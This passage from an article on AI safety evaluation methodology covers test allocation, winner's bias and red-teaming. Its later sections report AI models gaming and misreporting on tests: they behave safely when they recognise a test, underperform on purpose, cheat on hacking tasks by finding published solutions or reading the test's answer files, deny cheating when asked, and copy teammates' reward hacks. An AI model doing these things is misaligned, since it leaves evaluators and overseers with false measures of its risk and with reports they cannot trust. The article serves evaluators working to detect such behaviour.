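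2. **Draw the test items.** Sample them from the expected mix of use, put them in random order and set aside 300 for the last step. Arrange for people to check a random sample of any automated judge's verdicts.
3. **Run a pilot.** Give every configuration the same first 80 items. This takes 400 runs, a fifth of the budget.
4. **Allocate the next 1,300 runs.** Use OCBA in batches, with estimated rates that can't be exactly 0 or 1, and have every configuration take items in the same order. The counts should end near 713 for A, 629 for B, 198 for C and 80 each for D and E.
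5. **Select.** Name the configuration with the highest observed failure rate, and list any others that the data can't rule out.
6. **Re-estimate.** Run the selected configuration on the 300 reserved items, and report its failure rate on those items alone.

If all runs are independent, the chance of missing A is about 0.8%. Using all 2,000 runs for selection would lower this to about 0.4%, but the evaluator would then have no unbiased estimate of how risky the selected configuration is. Sequential Halving could replace steps 3 and 4, with an error probability of about 1.0%.

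### Why the winner's score is too high

A candidate can finish first because it is risky, because it had an unlucky set of runs, or both. Selecting the highest score therefore favours candidates whose scores are too high. If k candidates all have the same true failure rate p and n runs each, the highest observed rate exceeds p by about

e_k × √(p(1 − p)/n)

on average, where e_k is the expected maximum of k standard normal variables. It is 0.56 for two candidates, 1.16 for five and 1.87 for 20.

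If five configurations all fail 30% of the time and each gets 400 runs, the winner's observed failure rate averages 32.7%. With 20 models that also fail 30% of the time and 125 runs each, it averages 37.7%. The bias is much smaller when one candidate fails clearly more often than the others. For the actual rates in the running example, splitting the runs equally overstates the winner's rate by only about 0.2 percentage points.

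Adaptive allocation can make the systems that aren't selected as riskiest look safer than they are, because it may never correct a risk score that starts too low. A developer who reads those systems' scores as evidence of safety may be misled.

The 300 fresh runs avoid the winner's bias because they weren't used to select A. If A's true rate is 30%, they give a 95% interval of about 5 percentage points either way. The evaluator shouldn't pool them with the earlier runs, because that would bring back part of the bias. The evaluator also shouldn't switch to B if A's fresh score is disappointingly low, because that would make the fresh runs part of the selection.

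### Red-teaming tools

A red-teaming tool searches for inputs that make a system misbehave, usually with the goal of finding as many successful attacks as possible, like a bandit player maximising winnings. Suppose such a tool has some early successes against B by luck and then spends 1,900 of the 2,000 runs on it. Those runs would produce about 456 successful attacks but leave only 100 runs for the other four configurations combined. The evaluator would know B's weaknesses well but have little idea whether A was worse.

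The attacks can still be useful as test items. Gray Swan collects attacks for its tests through public competitions in which participants attack anonymous models. In the November 2026 competition, success rates per attempt ranged from 0.3% to 11.4% across 24 models. But if all the attacks come from a search against B, B will look worse than it should compared with the others. Collecting equal numbers of attacks from searches against each configuration reduces this problem.

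### Models that recognise tests or exploit them

The most serious objection to the protocol is that a model may behave differently when it recognises a test. If A recognises a fraction q of the items and behaves safely on all of those, its measured failure rate is 0.30 × (1 − q), which falls below B's 24% once q exceeds one fifth. More runs would then make the evaluator more confident that B is the riskiest. A model that deliberately underperforms on a test of dangerous capabilities causes the same mistake.

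An evaluator can look for this by mixing realistic items with obviously artificial ones of the same kind. If A fails 30% of 200 realistic items and 15% of 200 artificial ones, the gap is more than three and a half standard deviations, so chance is unlikely to explain it. Item predictions like those in PULSE might also expose a model that fails easy questions while passing hard ones. But a model that recognises both kinds of item, or underperforms consistently, could produce the same results as one that is safe or weak, and changing the allocation rule wouldn't distinguish them, so this objection remains.

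Asking a model whether it cheated is not a reliable check either. Constantin (2026) reports in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that all five models the UK's AI Security Institute tested on cyber tasks cheated, and that most would not admit it when asked.

Cheating can also make a model look more capable than it is. NIST, the US standards agency, warns that evaluators increasingly need to consider loopholes in their tasks. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, ran 22 models on 23 hacking tasks and audited every run. Under the ordinary prompt, the models passed 41.5% of tasks on average but solved only 26.1% without cheating, and cheating inflated some models' results by up to a factor of five. The models cheated by searching the internet for published solutions or reading the answers from the test's own files. An evaluator who ranked them by pass rate might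 therefore mistake the model that cheats most successfully for the most dangerous hacker. Auditing the runs largely solves this problem but requires a lot of reading.

### Unequal elicitation and changing versions

Elicitation means finding the prompts, tools and settings that bring out a behaviour. If an evaluator spends a week on one model and an hour on another, the ranking may reflect the difference in effort. Prompts alone can make a large difference. When Kouremetis told the models not to cheat and threatened them with failure, the average tendency to cheat fell from 33.0% to 8.5%. Cheating rose in four models, but each model had only 23 runs per prompt, so some of those increases could easily be due to chance.

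One reply is to give every model the same number of prompts and treat each combination of model and prompt as a candidate. The number matters because of the winner's bias. If a model has ten prompts, each with 40 runs and a true failure rate of 30%, its highest score will be about 41% on average. An equally risky model with one prompt would average 30%. Fresh runs correct the score, but the same effort may still work better on some models than others, since a developer knows how to prompt its own model better than a competitor's. The objection is weaker when all the candidates are configurations of one model.

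A hosted model can also change during the study. If A's failure rate drops from 30% to 20% halfway through, its average will be about 25%, barely above B's. The best defence is a fixed version that the provider promises not to alter. Evaluators who can't get one should report the dates of their runs. They can also spread each candidate's runs over the whole period and compare early results with late ones, but detecting a drop from 30% to 20% with 80% probability takes about 230 runs in each half, using a one-sided 5% test.

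### Candidates that were not selected

Naming the riskiest candidate does not show that the others are safe. Grok 4.7 cheated in about half its runs and still wasn't the worst model on Gray Swan's tracker. A procedure that concentrates runs on the candidates that look riskiest collects little evidence about the rest. In the protocol, E would typically fail 4 of its 80 runs, so its true failure rate could be as high as 11% at 95% confidence. An evaluator clearing configurations for release should test each one against a fixed limit, with enough runs to show that its failure rate is below the limit.

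Even a well-measured low rate may not apply in a different setting. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) reports 17 experiments with six frontier models and 20,111 agents that could see their teammates' submissions. Agents that rarely cheated alone usually cheated after seeing a teammate cheat. If the teammate's cheat had been accepted, 94% cheated, and 34% still did if an AI reviewer had rejected it. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

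An evaluator can test a team of models as a separate configuration. But 20 models already form 190 pairs, so the budget will rarely cover every combination that users might try.
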